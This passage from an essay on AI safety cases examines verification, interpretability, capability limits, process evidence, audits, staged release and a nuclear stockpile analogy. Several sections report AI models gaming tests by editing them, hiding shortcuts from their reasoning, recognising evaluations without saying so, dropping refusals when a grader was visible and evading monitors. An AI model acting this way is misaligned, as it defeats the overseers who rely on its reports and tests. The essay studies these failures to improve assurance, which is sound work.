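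For now, proofs that are easier to produce may be most useful for the ordinary software around a model. A sandbox, for example, can have a fairly clear specification, such as that data may leave only through named channels. Verifying the sandbox could rule out escapes through flaws in its code, as long as the specification covers them. But the proof would not cover every physical effect. Spectre, an attack made public in 2018, extracts secrets from the timing of a processor's operations, and seL4's proof did not cover timing. Verified code also would not have helped in Anthropic's summer incidents, where a setup error left an internet connection open.

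*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but does not treat it as a substitute for work on AI safety. That seems right for claims about what a model will try to do, but the software around the model can determine whether many claims about what it can access are true.

### Inspecting what a network has learned

Interpretability researchers study a network's weights and activations to work out what the network has learned and how it produces its outputs. If they succeeded completely, developers could read a trained network somewhat as programmers read code.

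Most of these methods still require running the model, since activations exist only while it processes an input. But the researcher can stop before the model writes a word or takes an action, which might help where the output itself is illegal or dangerous. This won't help an outsider with only black-box access.

#### Probes and features

The simplest tool is the linear probe. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with an imaginary network of three neurons. A researcher runs many texts about cats through the network and averages each neuron's activations, getting 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These numbers define a direction, and if the activations for a new text point strongly in that direction, the network is probably representing cats.

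The researcher checks how often the probe is right by trying it on texts whose subject is already known. This is simple for a subject like cats but difficult for deception, because the researcher needs examples in which the model is certainly deceiving someone.

A more ambitious approach is to list all the concepts a network uses. In 2023 researchers trained other networks to find combinations of neurons, called features, which often corresponded to concepts better than single neurons did. The results were less clear in larger models. Different teams found different features in the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, using features generally worked no better than simpler methods.

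#### Turning activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method whose output is easier for an analyst to read. The method trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the original's information.

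Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model could have blackmailed an engineer but declined. It gave ethical reasons and never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the method's descriptions of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the method detected that the model recognized the test in more than 5% of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, but in most of them the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned this.

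The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not require the sentences to be true, so a fluent description could mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore compared their findings with those of independent methods. They also gave the tool to automated auditors investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. These auditors did better than auditors without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. The misaligned model served as a positive control for the inspection method, but it is less informative about a model whose misalignment arose by accident and may look different inside.

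The tools also change quickly. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in *Circuits Updates* an improved way to read the concepts a model represents partway through its reasoning. The earlier version averaged measurements from many places in a text, and some were noisy enough to spoil the result. The new version largely discards noisy groups of measurements and filters out spurious words. In their evaluations, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but they describe the work as preliminary. An auditor who had used the older tool a few months earlier could have missed a concept without any sign of an error.

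#### Nanda's argument against relying on interpretability

A deceptive model might give the answers its developers want, but it would have more trouble disguising its computations. Many researchers therefore hoped that interpretability could provide highly reliable evidence against deception. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once shared this hope, but in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) he argues that people applied much stricter standards to behavioural tests than to interpretability, which has equally serious problems.

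Current tools miss things, and researchers seldom know the right answer to check them against. Models seem to contain some clean structure along with a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that a particular tool can't read them. Nanda's most important point for assurance is that finding no mechanism for deception is very different from showing that none exists. It is unclear whether researchers would have to understand 99% of a model or 99.99% to show that.

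One commenter proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a system from that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. Another replied that explanations so far had accounted for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they tried to explain. Even the remaining 0.1% of a model with a trillion weights would contain a billion weights, more than some complete language models have.

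Nanda still wants researchers to continue. An imperfect probe can catch problems that other methods miss, and probes use little enough compute to run all the time. Nanda is also unsure how far the pessimism applies if large numbers of capable AI systems start doing the research.

#### Reasons for more and less optimism in 2026

Later work has challenged part of this pessimism. In the autumn of 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that networks are far more orderly inside than most researchers believed. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights, Goodfire estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) have one main function. Some researchers at OpenAI greeted this as a historic breakthrough. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but warns against treating the 90% figure as a jump from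 the older figure of 1.7%, because the two measure different things.

If the estimate holds, it weakens the claim that networks are too tangled to understand. It does not solve Nanda's central problem, because many neurons that each have a harmless function may together produce harmful behaviour. Knowing what each neuron does would therefore not be enough to rule out such behaviour.

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring progress by experiment (Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team had long wanted to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within about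 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This includes catching misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of bad behaviour.

These teams changed priorities mainly because of urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read the reasoning may catch less. Anthropic also needs to explain real incidents, which often means finding out what the model was representing when it acted. A developer can't base a safety case today on a complete reading of its model, and these teams are no longer mainly working towards one, though their change of priorities doesn't show that full understanding is impossible.

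### Safety from what a system cannot do

It is sometimes easier to show that a system lacks the means to cause harm than to show that it would never try. An agent on a computer with no network connection can't email anyone, however badly it behaves. People who write safety cases call this an inability argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, cites a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks.

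An AI system may be unable to do something because it lacks the skill or because it lacks the means. A developer usually has to test a model's hacking skills to show that it can't write a working exploit, so restricting those tests removes much of the evidence. But a technician can show that a computer has no network connection by inspecting it.

#### Tools and permissions

Engineers can check many limits on tools without using a dangerous model, illegal images or weapon designs. They can log in with the agent's permissions and try to delete a file or reach an outside website. If someone had tried to reach a website from the environments in Anthropic's summer incidents, they would probably have found the open connection before Claude did.

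Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent with read-only access to a customer database can't delete it, but if the agent can also send email, it can leak the whole database. The analyst has to consider every route from what the agent can read to what it can change or send. Even a chatbot with no tools can persuade a person to run harmful code.

An ordinary check also becomes less reassuring as models get better at hacking, because a skilled agent may find a way out that the engineers never considered. If a technician tries to get out of a sandbox and fails, that is much stronger evidence that the sandbox will contain a weak agent than that it will contain one that can find new software flaws.

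#### Knowledge

Developers can also try to filter dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data or confine it to one part of the network. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes research from 2026 on isolating knowledge with both harmful and beneficial uses in separate modules, which the developer can switch on or off. A company might then give approved biologists a version with the biology module and everyone else a version without it.

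The developer would still need to check that the knowledge had not spread to other modules. A strong test would be to retrain the reduced model on a little relevant material and see how quickly the ability returned, but a restriction might forbid such a dangerous test. A model could also look up the missing information if it had web access, or work it out from ordinary science. So a record of what the developer left out is stronger evidence of what the model learned in training than of what it can do with help.

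Refusals and output filters are a weaker kind of limit. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies were right not to treat inconclusive tests as proof that the models lacked this ability. But the models may still have had it, and a learned refusal or filter can fail on an unusual prompt, so developers have to test these safeguards as they would any other behaviour.

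Strict limits make AI systems much less useful, because many customers want agents that can read their email, use the web and run code. An inability argument holds for one configuration, and a customer who connects a new tool may invalidate it within minutes.

### Which claims need no behavioural test

Premise 4 is therefore false for some narrow claims. A developer barred from all behavioural tests could still justify high confidence that a small controller stays within its limits, or that an agent has no direct way to spend money. The premise is much closer to true for the claim that a general-purpose chatbot or agent won't cause serious harm in open-ended use. No available proof covers that claim, and interpretability can't yet rule out the mechanisms that would cause such harm.

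| Method | Claims it can support without behavioural tests of the AI system | What someone still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about a network | Outputs stay within exact limits for every input in a stated range | Whether real inputs stay in that range and the limits are the right ones |
| Proof about software, including software that AI writes | The code meets its specification, for example by blocking unapproved connections | The specification, the hardware and the setup |
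| Guaranteed safe AI | A precisely defined harm is unlikely, where people can model the surroundings well | The world model's predictions, especially in new situations |
| Interpretability | A known warning sign was absent from the activations examined, which is weak evidence of safety in general | The tool's accuracy on models with known faults |
| Withholding tools and permissions | The system can't directly take certain actions | Combined permissions, setup errors and flaws in the barrier |
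| Withholding knowledge | The system did not learn certain material from its training data | Gaps in the filtering, and whether the system can look up, infer or relearn the material |

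## Evidence from how a system was built and how it behaves in use

Researchers once rewarded a game-playing AI for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of its training levels. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives this as an example of a model producing the right outputs for the wrong reasons. The AI would have scored perfectly in tests on similar levels. But someone who had read a list of its training levels could have guessed the fault without seeing it play, and would have known to test for it by moving the coin.

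Such a list is process evidence, which is evidence about how people developed and managed a system rather than how it behaves. Process evidence includes records of training data and rewards, minutes of pre-release reviews, logs of past incidents and staff qualifications. It also includes compliance with rules, such as a company's own published safety framework or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification under that standard applies to the company's management, so two products from one certified company can differ greatly in safety.

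Bans on dangerous or illegal tests don't affect most of this evidence. A British developer that can't lawfully ask its image model for an abuse image can still record how it filtered the training data. Outsiders see that record only if the company shows it to them, so the access auditors negotiate matters as much here as it does for tests.

### Faults that appear in the record first

The best argument for process evidence is that some faults can be seen in the record of how a system was built before they can be seen in its behaviour. Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Models in training often take shortcuts, such as editing a program's tests so that bad code passes, and they often discuss these shortcuts in their chain of thought. Google meant to penalise the shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning as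 well.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so a monitor that counted those terms would have recorded a large improvement. But features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned.

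In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the change is hard to attribute to training in general. However, one pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the accident to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

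An outsider with access only to the finished model would have read reasoning that seldom mentioned shortcuts, which is also what a well-behaved model would produce. The training record gives a reason to distrust that reasoning. Google still had to measure the model's behaviour to find out how much damage the mistake had done.

OpenAI found a similar error in the training of models it had already released. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated system scanned past training runs and found that graders (models that score other models' work) had seen the chain of thought in some of them. The affected runs had produced GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller models. OpenAI then tested whether monitors could still rely on those models' reasoning and found no clear loss, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

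Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that these tests removed about 80% of the extra worry that the error had caused. It explains the rest with a hypothetical model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and loses marks only for those. That grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so the penalty would affect about one attempt in 67,000. The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire while the rest of its reasoning, and its score on OpenAI's tests, stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that the error had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%. A better estimate would require knowing the total amount of training, which OpenAI treats as a commercial secret, so a restriction on records limited confidence here much as a restriction on tests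 would.

Records can also give reason to doubt a whole company. While training Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward, and took a long time to notice. It had already made a smaller error of the same kind with Opus 4.6, and an earlier one with Opus 4. The conclusion in the title of Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* seems fair. Three similar mistakes make it more likely that there are others in parts of training that nobody has checked, and no test of a single model could have shown that. But a careless company with poor records might have had nothing to report. Anthropic disclosed these errors itself, and OpenAI found its own only because it had built a scanner.

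The hazardous model that Anthropic trained in the summer of 2026 on environments that rewarded cheating is perhaps the clearest case. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that it did no worse than ordinary Claude Opus on alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It dropped such refusals when researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible to it. An evaluator using standard tests might well have passed this model, but would have had an obvious reason to add a grader after seeing the list of training environments.

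### Good process and bad products

Software engineers argued about process evidence long before chatbots existed. Makers of critical software would cite their use of approved practices as evidence that it was dependable. A committee of the US National Research Council objected to this in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), which puts the burden of proof on the developer and treats software as "guilty until proven innocent". The committee found so little evidence about which practices work that it called some claims of extraordinary dependability "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible".

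The committee's chair, Daniel Jackson of MIT, points out in his article *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* that an argument from process holds only if the process works, while direct evidence about the software doesn't depend on that. A hospital could follow every rule for buying an infusion pump and still get one that delivers the wrong dose.

A likelihood ratio shows how much passing a paperwork review should change a regulator's estimate that a model is unsafe. Suppose that 90% of acceptable models and 60% of unsafe ones would pass. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, and a regulator who began at even odds should still put the probability that the model is unsafe at 40%. If reviewers read only what the company chose to write down, the two percentages may be closer together, and a pass would lower that probability by less. These figures are invented because nobody has measured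 the real ones for AI developers.

That gap in the evidence has hardly closed since 2007. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 proposed requirements for robustness audits, and 81% of the ratings indicated agreement. The practitioners also suggested one more requirement, on components from outside suppliers. Knowing what practitioners think an audit should include is useful, but nobody has yet tested whether real audits that meet these requirements catch more faults.

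The committee recommended development practices that the best developers already used, but warned that they were "no silver bullet". It wanted developers to write a dependability case, a forerunner of the AI safety case, that combines tests with analysis and some evidence about the development process. Without evidence about process, a regulator can't know that the software in use is the software that engineers tested. This is a concern with AI models because developers often test several unfinished versions and release a later one.

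Jackson's advice to produce direct evidence is harder to follow for a neural network than for an infusion pump, because the pump's makers can analyse its code. If a restriction also removes some of the tests, an AI developer may have to rely on process evidence more than the committee would have liked.

### Audits with stated levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors examine whole companies, including their security, their safety decisions and the models they use only internally. An audit can range from a week of prompting to a long search through a company's files, so they use AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade audits by how much confidence the findings deserve.

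| Level | What the auditors do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on what the company tells them, and speak mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
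| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted, and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Gather enough evidence to rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the findings | Not yet feasible |

Readers can use the levels to see what could still be wrong after a favorable report. At AAL-1, the developer might have given the auditors false or selective information. According to the proposal, nobody can yet rule this out completely. Even the best audit available today therefore leaves the public partly dependent on the developer's honesty.

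Brundage and colleagues also want every conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. Things that change slowly, such as safety culture, would need only periodic assessment, while software would continuously check how the product behaves.

Several co-authors work for organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing. But the proposal would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties to companies, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and answer to a body that could revoke their accreditation.

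### What three American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers.

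New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time, but it adds an annual independent audit from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

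These laws mostly call for documents. California's, for example, requires no particular test or minimum score. It affects testing indirectly, because a company must describe how it assesses catastrophic risks and then follow that description. A company that promised very little could comply easily. In Illinois, the independent auditor may run tests or only read the company's files, and the law will produce much better evidence if auditors do both.

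The protection for whistleblowers may be one of the more valuable parts, because outsiders can put more trust in a company's reassuring report if its employees can safely contradict it. The deadlines for incident reports are less useful than they look, because a company can't report an incident until it notices it. Anthropic, for example, took two months to discover that Claude had sent a false tip to the police.

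### Releasing a system in stages

Developers can learn about a system by letting a few people use it before everyone else. *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*, in The Indian Express, reports that Google first gave the model to trusted cyber defenders on September 30, 2026. Google planned to release it next to paying developers and subscribers and then to the wider public, revising the safeguards along the way in response to early users.

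A staged release can find much rarer faults than a typical test. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 520 prompts would probably miss it, but a first stage of 50,000 conversations would produce five such answers on average and has a 99% chance of producing at least one. The company could then hold back the next stage while it fixed the fault. But about five people would already have received a dangerous answer. The calculation also assumes that early users resemble later ones, whereas professional cyber defenders, for example, probably make different requests than lonely teenagers do.

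In ordinary use, people also do things that testers never thought of, and a system has fewer signs of a test to respond to. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised laboratory tests and cut emissions while they lasted. Researchers had found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. AI models show a milder difference between tests and ordinary use. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which six models produced text expressing suspicion that they were being tested. This happened in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

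Someone has to notice failures, and a user who wanted help with a crime won't complain about getting it, so companies use other AI models to monitor conversations. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google uses several layers of classifiers and can take action against accounts. Such monitors can miss many violations. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. When it could also read GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning, it missed 51%. Exame notes that OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. Even so, if such a monitor flagged nothing, that would be weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

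People can disagree about whether a system is fair even when they have complete data from its use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score indicated the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both sides used the same records but defined fairness differently, so more data would not have settled the dispute.

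### How far a driverless car must drive

Driverless cars are about the best case for evidence from use, because companies know how far their cars have driven and people usually notice a crash. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used a US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2016. By the rule of three, a company's driverless cars would have to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that they do at least as well. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

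Waymo has now driven roughly that far, with more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 by its own analysis. But the calculation requires zero deaths, and in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another vehicle. Counting that death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, though it is debatable whether the crash should count against Waymo. The national figure also includes country roads and old cars, so it is a poor comparison for a modern fleet that drives mostly in cities.

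Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a difference in injury rates can be detected sooner. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If those drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, an illustrative figure, they would have had 1,080 over 270 million miles, and Waymo about 190. Luck can't explain a difference of that size. A biased choice of comparison might explain some of it, but probably not most.

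The injury data make it likely that Waymo's cars also kill fewer people, but a system could avoid almost every minor collision and still fail badly in some rare situation. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but the cars' good average over millions of ordinary miles was little evidence of how they would behave in these situations.

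Software updates make it harder to show safety from miles driven. A fleet might drive 10 million miles a month and get new driving software every month. If each update reset the count, a month without deaths would show only that the new version's rate was below 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human figure. Engineers would reasonably count some of the earlier miles toward the new version, but how many depends on showing, through tests or analysis, that the update changed little.

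A chatbot's developer can learn less about safety from use than Waymo can. It may know how many conversations people have had, but it has no human rate of harm per conversation for comparison, and the harm may happen weeks later where the developer never sees it. Some failures are also too serious to discover through use, since an image model's first failure may be an abuse image with a real child's face.

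Averages observed in use are even less helpful for judging the risk of catastrophe. Each car crash kills few people, so a company can compare the deaths its cars cause with those they prevent. But an AI system might save 1,000 lives a year and also have a 1% chance each year of helping someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. On average, it would cause 10,000 deaths a year, ten times as many as it prevented. Yet it would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and its record would look excellent throughout that time.

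## Nuclear weapons since the end of explosive testing

Nobody wants to learn about nuclear warheads by using them, and the United States carried out the last of its 1,054 nuclear tests on September 23, 1992. Since then, American engineers have had to judge whether ageing warheads would still work, and would still be safe to store, without setting one off. This is the best-known case of engineers replacing a full test with other evidence. It is in some ways a poor analogy for AI, but it shows how much effort replacing the tests took.

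### The Senate's argument about confidence

The halt was voluntary. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which the Senate debated in October 1999, would have made it permanent. In a letter that one senator read out in a *Senate Floor Speech*, six former secretaries of defense warned that over the coming decades "confidence in the reliability of our nuclear weapons stockpile would inevitably decline", and they expected this to make the weapons less of a deterrent.

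One of the six, James Schlesinger, thought the programme replacing the tests might begin to halt the decline in confidence around 2010, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile*. He said that how far confidence would have fallen by then was "a matter of judgment". The Heritage Foundation's *Executive Summary* went further, arguing that the country could not keep its weapons safe and reliable without tests and that the treaty would eventually disarm it.

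Some supporters of the treaty argued that the United States had an enormous lead in nuclear weapons and would be better off if every country stopped testing. They did not claim that the replacement for testing was perfect, and their argument could hold even if confidence in American warheads fell somewhat.

The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, when ratification needed 67 in favour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*. The United States still kept to its moratorium, so its engineers lost the evidence from explosions without a treaty that bound other countries to stop testing.

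### What replaced the explosions

The replacement programme, stockpile stewardship, cost about $4.5 billion a year when the Senate voted. Part of it is surveillance, in which technicians take warheads out of service each year, X-ray some and dismantle others to look for ageing and manufacturing defects. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) says that officials originally chose the number of inspections so that they would probably find a defect within two years. For example, if one warhead in ten had a defect, inspecting eleven a year would give a 90% chance of finding it in that time. At that rate, inspectors would probably miss a defect in one warhead in 1,000.

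Experiments reproduce parts of an explosion. At Los Alamos, scientists implode a mock-up containing a substitute for weapons plutonium and X-ray it from two directions. They can follow the implosion almost to the moment when a real weapon would explode. At Livermore, 192 laser beams create conditions similar to those in a nuclear explosion. Other studies, done without explosive tests, found that the plutonium cores of warheads should last at least 85 to 100 years, which removed one of the main worries about ageing.

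Computer simulations combine this evidence. Designers relied on simulations even when they could test, but their computing power grew about 100,000-fold between the mid-1990s and 2012. They check the simulations against new experiments and records of past explosions. Since 1996, the directors of the weapons laboratories have also sent the government a yearly written assessment of the warheads and of whether resolving any problem requires a test explosion.

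### Margins and uncertainties

To express how sure they are that a component will work, the laboratories compare the margin M, which is how far it performs above its failure point, with the uncertainty U in the estimate of M. If M is several times U, the component should work even if the estimates are somewhat wrong.

Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) explain the method with a petrol engine in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, written for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the fuel needs a spark of 20 millijoules to ignite and the spark plug delivers 50, so the margin (M) is 30. Engineers think the plug might deliver 5 less than they estimate and the fuel might need 5 more, so the uncertainty (U) is 10 and M/U is 3. Even if both estimates are off by 5, the plug still delivers 45 millijoules, more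 than enough for fuel that needs 25.

Now suppose the plug wears until it delivers about 32, and the engineers are less sure of this figure because they have tested few worn plugs. If it might deliver 10 less, the margin is 12, the uncertainty is 15 and M/U is 0.8. The spark could be as weak as 22 when the fuel needs 25. Before an engine fails, the engineers can fit a new plug, which raises the margin, or measure more worn plugs, which may reduce the uncertainty. Warhead designers can use the same reasoning to decide when to replace a warhead's gas bottle.

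The ratio is easy to misread. According to the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, the laboratories had not agreed whether U should mean one or two standard deviations, a common measure of spread. If the errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of 3 means about one failure in 740 if U is one standard deviation, and one in a billion if it is two. Large errors may be much more common in practice than a bell curve predicts.

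U is also harder to estimate. Designers may have left out some physics because they don't know it matters. For processes they understood poorly, they used four "knobs", numbers they adjusted until the simulation matched past tests. The Academies' reviewers concluded that only comparison with experiments can show how far a simulation's equations depart from reality, and that experts must still judge whether a new case is similar enough to the old ones.

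They also distinguished between two kinds of doubt that the same percentage can describe. If 10% of warheads fail because of random differences in manufacturing, firing two gives a 99% chance that at least one works. If instead there is a 10% chance that engineers have misjudged a material used in all of them, firing a second warhead does not improve the odds. Copies of an AI model share the same weights, so a mistake about what the model has learned applies to every copy.

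### What the reviewers and dissenters concluded

JASON found the method "highly promising" but unfinished. The National Academies called it sound and valuable but said it depended on expert judgment. In 2012 the National Research Council concluded that the United States could keep its weapons safe and reliable for the foreseeable future without nuclear explosions, as long as it paid for the work. The technical means for doing so were better than the council had expected ten years earlier.

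The council worried about whether the work would continue. Surveillance had not been supplying the data that later assessments would need, and skills could disappear. Factories made Fogbank, a material in the W76 warhead, in the 1980s. After production stopped, requalifying the process took substantial effort and was not finished until 2008.

JASON argued that past explosions were too few and too varied to give confident statistics about any one weapon, and that new underground tests would not change that. This weakens the case for resuming tests. By the arithmetic used earlier for chatbots, 20 successful explosions of one design would rule out only a failure rate above about 14%. Confidence in warheads therefore never came mainly from counting successful tests. Explosions were more useful for showing designers where their understanding was wrong.

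The test record also gives a rough measure of how often the designers were wrong. From informal conversations at the laboratories, JASON estimated that about 24 of the nearly 1,200 tests it counted, or 2%, had confounded the experts. It wanted a historian to make a proper count and publish it. By comparison, NASA once put the chance of a fatal space shuttle crash at one in 100,000, but the actual rate was between one in 100 and one in 50.

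Some specialists in the 1990s believed that no amount of other evidence could replace explosive tests. Others thought stewardship science was unnecessary because factories could rebuild each warhead exactly as before, but environmental rules and other obstacles made exact copies impossible. The Heritage Foundation later argued, in *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, that the problems of maintaining the arsenal had worsened since 1999.

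The dissenters are right that nobody has checked the programme's overall conclusion by exploding a warhead. The annual letters show that well-informed experts remain confident, but they could be wrong. Still, the programme has found and fixed real faults, which is better evidence than confidence alone. It seems to have shown that premise 4, the claim that nothing else makes up for lost tests, can be false for a very complicated machine.

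### American testing policy in late 2026

In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told senators that the government had not decided what form the testing would take, and he did not rule out underground explosions, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. He accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny, and said this put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage".

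The case for resuming explosive tests is mainly about rivals, although some experts want explosions to check ageing warheads. On September 30, the National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026). In mid-November, a Russian envoy still urged the nuclear powers to keep to their moratoriums and warned that Russia would respond in kind if another country tested (Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global. Rusia amenință cu un răspuns proporțional*). Days later, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

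### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

Five conditions seem to have made the substitution possible:

- more than a thousand earlier tests
- designs that hardly changed
- well-understood physics
- assessors with full access
- rival laboratories that checked each other's work

AI developers have run far more than a thousand tests, but often not the ones that a restriction forbids. Warhead designers could check their simulations against real explosions carried out before testing ended. The British ban on making abuse images was already in force when image models appeared, so developers had no lawful record of direct tests to check their indirect methods against. If ministers authorise testers, even a limited set of direct results could show how far those methods can be trusted. Developers could also record their predictions before each evaluation and publish how often they were wrong,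 as JASON wanted for warheads.

Results from old explosive tests remain useful because the warheads in service are still close to the designs that were tested. The National Research Council advised strict "change discipline" in 2002, and ten years later it accepted larger changes only within the range of tested designs. The National Academies note that designers of a proposed replacement warhead also began with tested designs. AI companies, by contrast, replace their models every few months, and two versions can behave very differently. Staying close to a tested version is the easiest of the five conditions to bring about, since a hospital could insist on keeping one version of a model for years, although its patients and their questions would still change.

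Weapons designers can use physics to calculate what happens between the cases they have tested. Researchers have no comparable theory of how a large network will respond to an untried prompt. A computer can simulate a nuclear explosion without causing one, but the only way to simulate a model's answer exactly is to generate it. If that answer is an illegal image or a working attack, the simulation produces it just as a test would.

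Weapons scientists have mostly used the margins method to judge whether a warhead will work when fired, in conditions that engineers can specify. An AI developer usually wants to show that a model won't do something, whatever people type. The method fits better where the developer can measure an ability. Suppose a model scores 30 on a test of weapons knowledge, experts think a score of 60 would make it dangerous, and better elicitation might add 20 points. The margin is 30 points and the uncertainty is 20, so the ratio is 1.5. It would fall below 1 if the next model scored 45.

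Access to information is easier to compare between the two fields. The laboratories that assess the warheads also designed them and hold the secret data, much as an AI developer holds its own weights and records. Outside evaluators of AI seldom see as much. Outsiders are not guaranteed access in the nuclear programme either. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the chair of a federal safety board told Congress the board had been refused unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases at the Nevada site.

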